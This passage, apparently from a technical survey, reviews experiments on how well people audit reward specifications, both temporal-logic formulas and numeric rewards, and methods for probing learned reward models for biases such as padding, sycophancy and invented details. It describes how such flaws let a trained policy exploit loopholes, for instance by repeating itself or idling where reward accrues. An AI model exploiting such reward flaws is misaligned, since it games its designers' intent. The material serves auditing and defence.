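Even when algorithms can check a symbolic reward, people still have to write it, read it and decide whether it matches what they wanted. Researchers in robotics and formal methods often assert that people can do this because formal specifications are "interpretable". In *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) looked for evidence of this in papers on temporal logic and interpretability from 2012 to 2022. They found 25 that claimed people can interpret formal specifications. Three of the 25 cited social science research in support, and none reported an experiment in which anyone except the paper's own authors tried to interpret a specification.

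### Does the formula guarantee a win?

Siu and colleagues then ran such an experiment themselves. They recruited 62 adults, some from a pool of volunteers from the general public and some from formal-methods research groups. Each person judged 30 cases from a set of 60. A case consisted of a starting position in a grid version of capture the flag and a specification in signal temporal logic (STL) that limited which plans the blue team could follow. Blue wins by reaching the flag and bringing it home while avoiding the red players, who never move. Participants chose one of three answers:

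- The specification is valid, because every plan that satisfies it wins.
- It is invalid, because no plan can satisfy it.
- It is invalid, because some plan satisfies it and loses.

An auditor has to answer the same questions about a reward, although nobody trained an agent on these specifications. If a designer rewarded an agent for satisfying the formula, a plan that satisfies it but loses would be a loophole. If no plan could satisfy the formula, the agent would never receive any reward.

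Participants first learned the rules and the notation and did practice questions with feedback. They earned money for each correct answer. On average they got 13.6 of the 30 cases right, or 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points.

The participants' average score of 45% was clearly better than the 33% expected from picking one of the three answers at random. But half of the specifications were valid, so a person who answered "valid" every time would score about 50%. The standard error of the participants' average is about 2.6 points, so the gap between 45% and 50% could be chance. Still, there is no sign that participants did better by reading the specifications than they would have by approving all of them. The score may slightly understate their ability, because a participant who saw that a specification was invalid but chose the wrong reason was marked wrong.

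Participants also tended to judge specifications valid whether or not they were. They were right more often than wrong about valid specifications, but wrong more often than right about specifications that allowed blue to lose, and both effects were large. Siu and colleagues suggest that people looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. For an auditor, wrongly approving a specification is the worse error because it leaves a loophole in place.

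Unfamiliar symbols do not fully explain the result. Participants saw specifications as raw formulas, indented English text or decision trees, and their accuracy did not differ significantly between the three formats, although they tended to prefer the text. Length does not explain it either. The specifications had 17 to 49 symbols, and within that range neither length nor depth of nesting significantly predicted errors. Siu told MIT News (2023) that the rule sets were no longer than a paragraph, much shorter than any real system's. Siu also said that researchers confuse precise semantics, which give a formula exactly one meaning, with interpretability, which depends on whether readers can work that meaning out.

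Thirteen of the 62 participants rated themselves as familiar with formal methods. Familiarity correlated weakly with higher scores (0.28). The familiar participants were very confident, and equally so whether they were right or wrong. The others were slightly more confident when they were right, but the difference was too small to be useful. An expert's confidence in a specification is therefore poor evidence that the specification is sound.

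### Asking people to produce example runs

Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), in *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, tested whether people would do better if they had to work through some examples before answering. The study used 55 adults and a simpler game, in which the blue agent had to reach a goal within 30 steps without coming within one square of a red player. Each participant judged ten specifications as "valid" or "invalid", so guessing would score 50%. The specifications were 43 to 97 symbols long, which was longer than those in the earlier experiment.

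A control group only answered "valid" or "invalid". Two other groups first had to draw runs on the grid. They needed three runs that satisfied the specification and won to answer "valid", or one that satisfied it and lost to answer "invalid". For one of these groups, software checked each run and rejected any that broke the specification.

| Group | Average accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
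| Answered without drawing runs | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Drew runs, without checking | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Drew runs, with checking by software | 67% | 40 minutes |

Overall accuracy was 65%. Every group did better than guessing, but the differences between groups were not significant, even though drawing runs roughly doubled the time. Hurley and colleagues excluded eight people who had given up on the task, which probably raised the averages, and separately analysed four others who thought aloud. With 13 to 15 people left in each group and scores that varied this much, the experiment could easily have missed a real gain of ten percentage points. Accuracy rose from 45% in the first experiment to 65% in the second, but this does not mean that people had improved, because the number of possible answers fell from three to two.

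When no software checked their work, 34% of the runs people drew broke the specification they were supposed to satisfy. Some were off by one step on a time limit, and others ignored whole parts of the formula. But understanding the formula was not enough to answer correctly. On invalid specifications, wrong answers were more likely than right ones to come with correctly drawn runs.

A single losing run proves that a specification is invalid, but three winning runs don't prove that it is valid, because an invalid specification may still allow many winning runs. Someone who understands the formula well can therefore draw three good runs and confidently approve a specification with a loophole. One participant avoided this mistake by imagining that the robot was "suicidal" and wanted to be tagged, then checking whether it could reach the goal in time. A model checker also searches for violations.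 Hurley and colleagues suggest that software could generate such edge cases and show them to people, who would then only have to judge whether each one is acceptable.

### Translating between English and logic

In capture the flag, a participant has to understand the formula and also think through everything it allows. Translation tasks test only whether the participant understands the formula. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) studied translation tasks in *Little Tricky Logic* after two team members attended a talk in which a roboticist introduced LTL and made a mistake. Neither the speaker nor the audience, some of whom knew LTL, noticed it.

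Their participants translated short formulas into English, as an auditor does when reading a specification, and English sentences into formulas, as a designer does when writing one. Greenman, Prasad and colleagues later gave similar tasks to other groups in *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*. Some of these groups also worked with the version of LTL for runs that end. The table gives the share of wrong answers, with the 2022 study in the first three rows.

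| Participants | Formula into English | English into formula |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students of applied logic | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers who knew some LTL | 15% | 28% |
| 11 students of applied logic, thinking aloud | 24% | 47% |
| 24 students of embedded systems, new to LTL | 39% | 63% |
| 18 students of a course on automated agents | 16% | 25% |
| 24 people, mostly from a symposium on temporal logic | 20% | 34% |

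The questions differed between the two studies, and the symposium participants had less time than the students, so small differences between rows mean little. In every row, though, people made more mistakes writing formulas than reading them. Specialists got about a third of their written formulas wrong, for sentences as simple as "the red light is on exactly once". A designer who has a language model write the formula avoids the harder task but still has to read the result.

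Many of the errors follow patterns. Two of these patterns are easy to see in the coffee errand, which uses the propositions c (picks up coffee), o (in the office) and d (on a plant).

**The missing "always".** Suppose a designer wants the robot to stay off the plants from the moment it picks up coffee. The correct formula and a common attempt are

```
correct:  G(c -> G(not d))
attempt:  G(c -> not d)
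```

where G is the "always" and the arrow means "if ... then". The attempt forbids plants only at the step when the robot picks up the coffee. The run {c}, {}, {d}, {o} satisfies it, even though the robot walks across a plant two steps later. The outer "always" makes the inner one feel unnecessary, and a reader who makes the same assumption will approve the formula.

This was the most common error in the formulas written by Greenman and colleagues' participants, and it has persisted. *A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2025) describes a free online tutor whose roughly 254 users had answered 2,261 questions by April 2025. They got 23% wrong, and misplaced assumptions about "always" accounted for 29% of the wrong answers, more than any other misconception. That share partly reflects which wrong options the tutor offers, since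 it builds them from known misconceptions.

The LTL formula `(not o) U c` means that the robot stays out of the office until it picks up coffee, and that it does pick up coffee at some point. Many people give "until" a weak reading, which leaves out the second requirement. They wrongly judge the formula true on the run {}, {}, {}, where the robot stands in the corridor until the episode ends. Half of the 57 students made this mistake at least once, as did two of the researchers.

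An auditor who reads "until" in the weak sense would falsely report that a robot can earn the reward by doing nothing. The opposite mistake is more dangerous. Some temporal logics have a separate weak operator, and a designer who uses it while expecting the strong meaning lets an idle robot earn the full reward.

Researchers also made the subtler mistake of assuming that "eventually" refers to the first time something happens. To say that the robot picks up coffee exactly once, one might write `F(c and X G(not c))`, where F means "eventually" and X means "at the next step". But this formula requires only that there be a last pickup, so the run {c}, {}, {c}, {o} satisfies it even though the robot picks up coffee twice. Four of the researchers' formulas had this flaw, and Greenman and colleagues found the same assumption in a published robotics paper.

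Replacing symbols with English words can introduce new errors. The students used a tool that writes X as `after`, and some of them wrote `after` as they would in English, to say that one event follows another. But the tool's `after` applies to a single formula, and the tool treated a space between two formulas as "and". It therefore accepted the students' text as a valid formula with a different meaning. The board that oversees the language agreed to change the rule about spaces.

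People without training in logic can sometimes do well with the right interface. *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) tested ASQ-IT, a system in which users describe behaviours of a simulated driving agent, which the system handles as queries in temporal logic. Participants with no training in logic could express such queries and understand the output, though some confused being behind another car with being in front of it, and some ignored constraints they did not understand. But looking for examples of a behaviour is easier than auditing a reward, because one matching run is enough to answer a query, while an auditor has to consider every run that receives reward.

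### Writing a reward of four numbers

Temporal logic's unfamiliar notation may make it harder for people to work with than ordinary numbers. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) gave a very simple numerical reward to 30 people with reinforcement learning experience, most of them doctoral students.

The task, called Hungry Thirsty, uses a small grid with food in one corner, water in another and some walls between them. An episode lasts 200 steps, and at each step the agent moves, eats or drinks. The agent is hungry unless it ate at the previous step. It can eat only at the food, and only if it is not thirsty. At each step it becomes thirsty with probability 0.1, and it stays thirsty until it drinks at the water. The goal is to be hungry for as few steps as possible.

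The reward depends only on whether the agent is hungry and whether it is thirsty, so a complete specification has four numbers. One correct solution is 1 whenever the agent is not hungry and 0 otherwise. The participants had an hour to choose the numbers and the learning algorithm, train agents and submit their best design. Booth and colleagues then computed the best policy under each submitted reward and compared its performance with that of the best policy for the real goal. With food and water in adjacent corners, 25 of the 30 rewards passed. With food and water in opposite corners, only 14 passed, and the other 16 (53%) failed to encode the task.

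One participant reasoned that it is best to be neither hungry nor thirsty, that being hungry and thirsty is worst, and that avoiding thirst matters more than avoiding hunger. This led to the following rewards:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| **Hungry** | −1 | 0.3 |
| **Not hungry** | −0.35 | 1 |

The best policy under this reward is to stay at the water and drink forever, even though each number looks sensible. A rough calculation shows why. It assumes that the food is nine steps from the water, the longest distance on the 4 × 4 grid, and that an agent that drinks at every step never becomes thirsty. It ignores discounting and the end of the episode. An agent that stays at the water is then hungry but not thirsty, and earns 0.3 per step.

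The alternative is to make trips to the food. Assume, generously, that the agent never becomes thirsty on the way there. An average trip then looks like this:

| Part of the trip | Steps | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Walk to the food, hungry | 9 | 9 × 0.3 = 2.7 |
| Eat until thirst strikes | 10 | 9 × 1 − 0.35 = 8.65 |
| Walk back, hungry and thirsty | 9 | 9 × (−1) = −9 |
| Drink | 1 | 0.3 |
| **Total** | **29** | **2.65** |

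That is 0.09 per step, less than a third of what the agent earns by staying at the water, and the generous assumption raises even this figure. With a 10% chance of thirst at each step, the agent becomes thirsty on 61% of walks to the food and has to turn back. Including those failed trips lowers the average to −0.08 per step. The agent therefore earns more reward by staying at the water, even though it would spend roughly 45 of its 200 steps without hunger if it made the trips and none if it stayed.

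The obvious repair, changing the reward for being hungry but not thirsty from 0.3 to 0, does not work. Staying at the water then earns 0, but even the lucky trip earns 8.65 − 9 = −0.35, because the penalty on the walk back is larger than everything the agent gains by eating. Another participant noticed this and said that the agent "knows it will be penalized on the way back".

Whether a reward works can also depend on the layout. A different participant chose −0.05 for hungry and thirsty, 0.5 for having just one of the two needs met, and 1 for having both met. Under the same assumptions, but including the failed trips, making trips earns 0.62 per step when the food is three steps away and 0.39 when it is nine. Staying at the water earns 0.5 in both cases. Booth and colleagues likewise found that this reward worked in adjacent corners and failed in opposite ones. A designer who tested it only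 in an easy layout would have seen a well-behaved agent. At some point in the session, the same participant had warned that rewarding the agent for having just one need met would make it collect reward at the water.

The cause was usually a misunderstanding of what the numbers do. Most of the experts (83%) chose them by ranking how good each state is, but a learning algorithm maximises the sum over time, so a mediocre state that the agent can occupy forever may add up to more reward than an excellent one that takes effort to reach. Only 30% mentioned anything like this. The designers could easily read all four numbers, but an audit requires predicting which behaviour the reward favours, and that takes a calculation few people do in their heads.

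Training agents and watching them did not reliably correct the mistakes. Twenty-two participants had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in the easy layout. Fifteen of them had earlier tried a reward that performed much better than their final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms. Booth and colleagues also trained agents on 5,196 different rewards for this task and ranked the rewards by the agents' real performance. When they changed only the discount factor, from 0.99 to 0.8, the new ranking had almost no correlation with the old one (0.07). They take their results as support for inverse reward design, which treats a written reward as evidence about the designer's intent instead of a full statement of it.

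### Checking a reward against ranked runs

If people struggle to predict behaviour from a specification, they could instead rank some example runs and let software check whether the reward produces the same ranking. The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient scores that agreement from −1 to 1.

The reward that keeps the agent at the water can serve as a test. Take three runs with the food nine steps away:

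| Run | Steps without hunger | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| Makes trips to the food | about 45 | about −17 |
| Stays at the water and drinks | 0 | 60 |
| Does nothing, away from the water | 0 | about −190 |

A person who cares only about hunger ranks the trips first and ties the other two runs. The reward agrees that trips are better than doing nothing (P = 1), disagrees about trips and staying at the water (Q = 1), and separates the two runs that the person ties (Y = 1). The coefficient is

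```
(1 - 1) / sqrt((1 + 1 + 0)(1 + 1 + 1)) = 0
```

This is a clear warning, and nobody had to calculate the best policy to get it. As with the abandoned cup, though, the warning depends on which runs are sampled. Without the agent at the water, the coefficient would be a perfect 1. Muslimani and colleagues recommend sampling different kinds of runs, and generated theirs with agents partly trained on different rewards. In Hungry Thirsty, scores from 12 such runs correlated highly with scores from 1,200, which suggests that a person may not have to rank many runs.

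Their 2025 study also tested whether the coefficient helps people. It showed 11 practitioners pairs of Hungry Thirsty rewards, along with an expert's ranking of 12 runs, and asked them to choose the reward that fitted the ranking better. With only the rewards and the ranked runs, the practitioners picked the reward that trained better agents 65% of the time, and more than half did no better than chance. With the coefficient they were right 93% of the time, and with an added plot of the two rankings, 95%. They also reported a lower mental workload. One participant wrote that it was "very hard to just look at the reward function and guess" what would happen.

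The "expert" in this study was the task's own performance measure, which never makes mistakes, and the time comparison left out the work of ranking the runs. A 2026 study by Muslimani and colleagues was more realistic. Eleven practitioners adjusted the eight weights of a reward for Lunar Lander, a simulation in which a spacecraft has to land between two flags, to match the choices of a human expert who had compared pairs of video clips. All 11 could see how much reward their weights gave each run, but only six saw the coefficient.

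Agents trained on the rewards of those six landed on the pad in 63% of attempts on average, compared with 20% for the other five. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.042), but its size is very uncertain because the groups had only six and five people. Participants still had to adjust their weights many times, on average 44 times with the coefficient and 50 times without it.

These are the most encouraging results from the experiments with people described here, but they don't favour symbolic rewards, because the coefficient also applies to learned rewards. Practitioners did better when they relied less on reading the specification.

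### Experience, tools and the missing comparison

All of these experiments are small. The 53% failure rate among experts encoding Hungry Thirsty, for example, has a standard 95% confidence interval of about 36% to 71%. Each of the main results comes from only one or two kinds of task, and two research groups, at MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Brown University, were involved in most of the work on temporal logic. The overall pattern is more reliable than any single percentage, because people, including specialists, made frequent mistakes with three different notations.

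Lack of practice probably explains some of the mistakes. Many participants in the capture-the-flag experiments were new to temporal logic, and Siu and colleagues note that even experts in formal methods rarely practise checking specifications by hand. They cite earlier research on Z, another specification language, in which years of experience predicted accuracy better than the type of training did. A company that specialised in auditing rewards could train its staff for longer than an hour, but the error rates of the researchers in the translation studies suggest that training would reduce the mistakes without eliminating them.

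A stronger objection is that participants worked without the tools that make formal languages attractive. A model checker could have answered every capture-the-flag question exactly, because the rules for winning are easy to formalise. The 45% and 65% scores are therefore weak evidence of how well a person with a model checker would do. But Hurley and colleagues used winning as a stand-in for goals that are hard to formalise, such as completing a task safely. For those goals, a model checker can only check the specification against another formula that someone has to write. Greenman and colleagues add that a tool finds no counterexample if the system and the formula contain the same mistake. The experiments were also easier than a real audit in one respect, because participants knew exactly what counted as a win.

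None of these experiments had a group that audited a neural reward model, which is the most serious gap for comparing the two kinds of reward. A score of 45% on formulas does not show that formulas are harder to audit than networks. People auditing a network would look at its scores for example runs instead of reading its weights.

Recent experiments with learned rewards have instead measured how well people can teach a reward. In the user study in *CRED* (2026), participants compared pairs of robot behaviours using instructions that defined a true reward. For a tabletop task, the rewards learned from their answers had a median correlation of 0.97 with the true reward when the paper's own method chose the comparisons, and 0.75 and 0.51 when two other methods chose them. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) describes a similar study. Participants knew that a robot should keep a mug upright, stay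 close to the table and keep away from a laptop and a person, and they answered ten questions per task.

The 0.97 figure is hard to compare with the results of the experts who wrote four numbers by hand, although it looks far better. The true rewards in *CRED* were weighted sums of features of the robot's path, a much simpler target than human judgments of prose. Neither study's main measure of success involved participants predicting what the finished reward would score highly.

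Research on learned rewards also has too few tests with people. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) cites a review of preference-learning methods published between 2012 and 2024. The review found that researchers had tested fewer than half of the methods on people other than the authors. That is still better than none of 25, but those tests also mostly concern teaching.

No published experiment seems to have directly compared audits of symbolic and learned rewards. A fair experiment would put the same loophole into a formula and a neural reward model. One group would read the formula and query it with a model checker, while the other would use the neural reward model to score any runs they chose. The researchers would then count how many people in each group found the loophole in the same amount of time.

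## Experiments that probe learned reward models

Although a neural reward model has no table of states or propositions to look up, an auditor who has its weights can run it on any input, calculate how the score responds to small changes in that input, and inspect the network's intermediate values. Researchers have built auditing methods on all three techniques, first for rewards in simple games and more recently for reward models that score text.

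### Saliency maps

Michaud, Gleave and Russell knew of no earlier attempt to apply neural-network interpretability methods to reward functions when they wrote *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020). They argued that a reward may be easier to understand than a policy, much as a passenger who can't predict a driver's turns can still predict that the car will reach the airport.

A saliency map shows how strongly the reward would respond to a slight change in each pixel of an input image. In one test, an agent earned 1 for reaching a goal block in a small grid, and a network learned to predict this reward from the images before and after each step. The correct rule needs both images, because the agent covers the goal when it arrives. But the maps showed that the network relied almost entirely on the second image. Michaud and colleagues guessed that it had instead learned to give 1 if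 no goal is visible and 0 otherwise.

They tested the guess on handmade images. When they deleted the goal, the network returned about 1. When they added a second goal and placed the agent on the first, it returned about 0. The two rules give the same rewards on ordinary runs, so watching those runs would not have revealed the mistake. In the Atari game Seaquest, a related method that blurs one patch of the screen at a time showed that another network relied mostly on the score display.

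A saliency map shows which parts of the input a network is sensitive to, but a person still has to guess what rule the network learned and test that guess. The map also doesn't show whether a wrong rule matters. Agents trained on the faulty reward learned for the grid did about as well as agents trained on the true reward, even in a grid with two goals. To find a case where the faulty rule would do serious harm, Michaud and colleagues had to imagine an object that removes every goal when the agent touches it.

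### Scoring every one-token answer

When answers are very short, an auditor can score every possible answer instead of guessing which ones to test. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) did this with ten open reward models of 2 to 27 billion parameters. Their main prompt was "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", and two variants asked for the best and the worst thing ever. For each prompt, they scored every token in the model's vocabulary, about 128,000 for models built on Llama 3 and 256,000 for those built on Gemma 2.

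The result is a complete ranking, the closest equivalent for a large reward model to searching a reward machine exhaustively. The rankings differed greatly even between two models from the same developer. One ranked words such as "love" and "wonder" highest and words for violence lowest, while the other ranked "freedom" first and fragments of computer code near the bottom.

Both models also gave very low scores to some words for minority groups. In one of them, "homosexuals" scored below "jihadists". Christian and colleagues suspect that such words appear mostly in rejected answers in the training data, and that training meant to make models harmless therefore lowered the scores of the words themselves. Common words also tended to score higher than rare ones. This effect, adjusted for how positive or negative each word is, was significant in eight of the ten models for the "worst thing" prompt,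 but in only two for the "best thing" prompt.

Some of these differences come from the language model that a reward model is built on. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, traced differences in values between reward models to their Llama and Gemma base models. The differences persisted when they trained their own reward models on different base models while controlling for the preference data. An auditor who checked only the preference data would miss this bias.

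The method stops working almost as soon as answers get longer. Suppose an auditor can score 10,000 answers per second:

| Length of answer | Possible answers (128,000 tokens) | Time to score them all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 128,000 | 13 seconds |
| 2 tokens | 16 billion | 19 days |
| 3 tokens | 2 million billion | 6,600 years |

For longer answers, Christian and colleagues used a search guided by the network's gradients. Such a search can find answers with extreme scores, but it can't guarantee finding all of them. One-token rankings may also be of little use for predicting how the model scores a page of medical advice.

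### Changing one thing at a time

Most audits of longer answers use counterfactual pairs, two answers to the same prompt that differ, as far as possible, in only one respect. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. A user says that a model's accuracy was 68% and should be about 70%, give or take 2 points, after an update, and asks what to expect. The plain answer is "You can expect around 70% accuracy." The padded version adds a second sentence repeating the first.

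Adding a wrong answer, with and without padding, makes it possible to see whether the padding matters. The scores here are invented:

| Answer | Correct? | Padded? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: around 70% | yes | no | 2.0 |
| B: around 70%, said twice | yes | yes | 2.8 |
| C: around 75% | no | no | 1.5 |
| D: around 75%, said twice | no | yes | 2.3 |

A scores higher than C, so this reward model would pass an ordinary accuracy test. But padding raises the score by 0.8 whether the answer is right (B over A) or wrong (D over C), even though it adds no information. Being right raises the score by only 0.5, so the padded wrong answer D scores higher than the plain correct answer A. A policy trained on these scores could gain more from repeating itself than from getting the number right.

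One set of answers proves little, because the second sentence also changes the wording and tone. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, therefore average over many prompts and rewrites:

```
bias strength = average of [ r(answer with the feature) - r(answer without it) ]
```

Three language models from different companies do the rewriting, so that one model's habits are less likely to produce the result. This doesn't guarantee that only the intended feature changes.

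Length and formatting are the easiest features to test because ordinary code can measure them. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) measures length in characters and counts paragraph breaks. In *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026), a language model writes each suspected shortcut as a line of code that returns true or false for any text, which gives an auditor a precise symbolic hypothesis about a neural network. On reward data, though, *UNMASK* looks only for correlations between these features and the preferred answers, which shows which shortcuts a reward model could learn from the data but not which ones it uses.

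### Length, hedging and flattery in current models

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested four reward models at or near the top of a public leaderboard and one older model, DeBERTa. To test the effect of length, they used school mathematics problems, each with a concise correct answer (171 words on average), a wrong answer of similar length (184 words) and a padded correct answer (477 words). If length has no effect, both correct answers should score higher than the wrong one equally often.

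All five models failed this test, but in different ways. DeBERTa could barely distinguish correct answers from wrong ones at normal length, yet usually scored the padded correct answers above the wrong ones. Several newer models penalised padding and sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the old preference for long answers, and seem to have introduced a preference for short ones.

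Hedging lowered scores too. Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of some answers. All five models tended to score wrong answers higher without the hedge, which is the opposite of what a user needs. When the correct answer was hedged, the models' accuracy fell by 22.6% on average.

To test for sycophancy, the tendency to reward agreement with the user, the researchers added the user's suggestion to the question. They kept only questions where the reward model ranked the correct answer first without the suggestion.

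| Reward model | Favoured the user's wrong answer | Favoured the user's correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 63% | 60% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58% | over 99% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43% | 84% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 31% | 89% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 24% | 96% |

An ideal reward model would score 0% in the first column and 100% in the second. An audit needs both columns because the AllenAI model is almost perfect when the user is right but sides with more than half of the users who are wrong.

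These clear results are possible because the questions have known answers. It is much harder to lengthen advice or an essay while holding its quality fixed, and developers most need a learned reward model for those tasks.

### Explanations from a second model

An auditor who tests features one by one must first choose them. He et al. instead trained a language model to propose them. It takes a prompt and two answers, marked to show which one the reward model scored higher, and writes short explanations for the higher score, such as "uses a more formal style".

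The researchers then tested each explanation in both directions. A rewriter added the feature to the lower-scoring answer, which should raise its score, and removed it from the higher-scoring answer, which should lower it. Explanations that passed both tests became positive examples for further training, and the rest became negative examples.

After this training, 38% to 48% of explanations passed both tests, depending on the reward model and the explainer's size. The pass rate was 35% to 38% for GPT-4o without special training, and 19% to 23% for an older method that used a fixed list of features. Even the best version failed more than half the time, though the rewriter may have caused some of the failures.

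The explanations did much better on a second measure. In 82% to 92% of cases, a judge could predict from the explanations alone which answer the reward model had scored higher. The difference between the two measures matters for an audit because an explanation can predict a score well by describing a feature that usually accompanies the real cause. Only the edits test whether changing the feature changes the score.

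Using just 50 pairs scored by one reward model, RM-Mistral-7B, He and colleagues identified six suspected biases. These include biases toward padding, formal language, repeating the user's details, a more assertive tone, and precise-looking uncertainty, such as a stated confidence of 80% to 90%. Fein and colleagues found that hedging lowered scores in other reward models, but "bias against uncertainty" is probably too broad a description, since reward models may penalize vague hedges but favor numerical ones.

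### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder lets researchers examine the inside of a reward model, which counterfactual tests treat as a black box. At each layer, the reward model represents a text as a list of thousands of numbers, most of which mean nothing on their own. The autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild this list using only a few active features from a much larger set. A person then reads the texts that activate a feature most strongly, names the feature, and checks how the reward changes when it is removed.

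Riggs and Brinkmann (2024), in *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, applied sparse autoencoders to an open reward model with 7 billion parameters and extracted about 32,000 features from each of six layers. They report missing some of the features that affect the reward, and they were unsure whether the method works better than looking at what the model scores highly and working out the shortcuts by hand. Wang and colleagues had little success when they first used such features to look for biases.

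*BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) avoids the naming problem by choosing the names first. During training, it ties features to attributes such as length, confidence and sycophancy, using controlled rewrites and natural differences between answers. This makes those features readable but gives up much of the original appeal, since the method can only measure attributes someone has already thought of.

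### Biases that nobody listed

Wang and colleagues attack that problem directly. They wrote 20 topics, such as debugging code or questions about political figures, and had language models generate user prompts for each. Their system then works in rounds:

1. A language model reads sampled answers with their rewards and suggests features that might raise the score.
2. Another model rewrites answers with and without each feature, and the reward model scores both versions.
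3. A stronger language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, judges which version is better.
4. The system keeps the features that the reward model favours most and the judge likes least, and asks for variations on them.

The search on Skywork-V2-8B, which led its benchmark at the time, produced 17 candidates in 7 of the 20 topics. Ten of the candidates held up on new prompts for both the reward model and the judge.

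The strangest candidate was putting three spaces between words, which a person would probably not think to put on a checklist. One sampled answer contained a typo, so the system first suggested spelling mistakes, which lowered the reward. It then suggested repeated words, which lowered the reward further, then extra spaces, which raised it, and finally triple spaces. The judge preferred the triple-spaced version in only 3% of pairs in that round.

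A more worrying finding is that invented details raised the score by 2.52 on average when users asked about events that never happened. Under the Bradley-Terry model, that gap corresponds to a 93% chance that a person would prefer the answer with the invented details, but the judge preferred it in 16% of pairs.

To see what the search might miss, the researchers planted artificial biases in a reward model, such as one towards answers that begin with "Sure". The search's first step often suggested the right feature, even when random noise far outweighed the planted bias. It did much worse when almost all or almost none of the sampled answers had the feature, so the search might never have tried triple spaces without that one typo.

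The judge is also a weak point, because it stands in for the designers' intent. One of the 17 candidates was suggesting that a distressed user who believes in a conspiracy theory see a mental health professional. Whether rewarding this suggestion is a bias or good sense depends on what the designers want, which more scoring cannot determine.

### What a repair changes

Replacing one proposition fixed the coffee formula. Developers can't repair a network this way because it has no identifiable line that rewards padding, so they have to retrain the model or edit its internal numbers.

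He and colleagues retrained. They took pairs of answers, added a bias such as padding to the worse answer, and trained the reward model to keep ranking it lower. As a control, they trained other copies on the same amount of ordinary preference data. The table gives accuracy on RewardHackBench, a test of resistance to such tricks:

| Reward model | Before | After ordinary data | After targeted data |
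|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX-LLaMA3 | 70.2% | 74.8% | 77.8% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 70.2% | 76.2% | 78.7% |
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-1.7B | 76.9% | 77.6% | 78.0% |

Ordinary data alone produced at least 60% of each gain, so knowing the biases helped less than the first and last columns suggest. It helped more on a second benchmark, JudgeBiasBench, where RM-Mistral-7B gained 5.5 points with targeted data and 1.1 with ordinary data.

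Editing is cheaper. In many reward models, the last step multiplies a list of numbers h by a list of weights w and adds up the results. Fein and colleagues average h over padded answers and over concise ones, and take the difference as the direction p that stands for length. They then remove that direction from h:

```
h' = h - (p · h) p        (p has length 1)
```

Suppose h has only two components, correctness and length, with weights 1 and 0.4. A short correct answer (2, 1) scores 2.4, and a long wrong one (1, 5) scores 3.0. Removing the length direction leaves scores of 2 and 1, so the correct answer ranks first.

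In DeBERTa, this edit reduced the correlation between reward and length from 0.61 to 0.07. Across the five models, average accuracy on a general benchmark fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%. Fein and colleagues call such a loss acceptable if it is reliably under 5 points. That threshold is generous, since about 5 points separate first and fifth place on the benchmark's leaderboard.

The toy example works because length and correctness are separate numbers. Agreement with the user is tied to correctness, because it is a good sign when the user is right. Fein and colleagues found no edit of this kind that reduced agreement with wrong users without reducing agreement with right ones or causing other harm. The strength of an edit also matters. The full-strength edit for expressed confidence raised the correlation between confidence and correctness from 0.18 to 0.39 in Skywork-Qwen-8B, but lowered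 it from 0.35 to 0.13 in Skywork-Llama-8B.

Liu and colleagues edit the weights w instead, and choose which attributes to correct for each new dataset. Across five reward models, accuracy rose by an average of 8.3, 18.0 and 6.9 points on three benchmarks. The largest gain was on pairs where style and human preference conflict. On those pairs, RM-Mistral-7B's accuracy rose from 20% to 56%, slightly above the 50% expected from random guessing.

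A correction can also succeed on the measure used to test it and fail on another. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, re-examined a published correction for length bias. With all prompts pooled, it cut the average correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04. But a policy is optimised by comparing answers to the same prompt, and in those comparisons the four newer reward models now penalised length. In three of them, the link between reward and length was stronger than before the correction.

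Lamparth and colleagues also prove that a repair can have different outcomes that no score computed from the audit data can distinguish, even if the auditor knows the true quality of every answer in the data. They construct four cases with the same reward model, repair and audit data, which differ only in the policy that developers start from. In the first case, the repair works. In the second, it works but also strengthens a different bias. In the third, the different bias grows and true quality doesn't improve. In the fourth, the repair overshoots and quality falls. The proof uses an idealised mathematical setting and doesn't show how often this problem occurs, but none of the 30 published works on mitigation that they surveyed reported enough evidence to rule it out.

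### Would millions of test cases be enough?

Defenders of learned reward models can reply that scoring is fast. A person takes minutes to judge one temporal logic formula, while a reward model can score a million answers overnight. If an auditor draws a million cases at random and finds no failure, the true failure rate is below about 3 in a million, with 95% confidence. That would be excellent evidence for many engineering purposes, and an auditor can get it without understanding the network.

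The reply is convincing for biases that are common and easy to recognise. An auditor can test whether padding an answer raises its score without a theory of reward models. The tests also run on whole answers, so they won't miss a failure because a proposition was left out.

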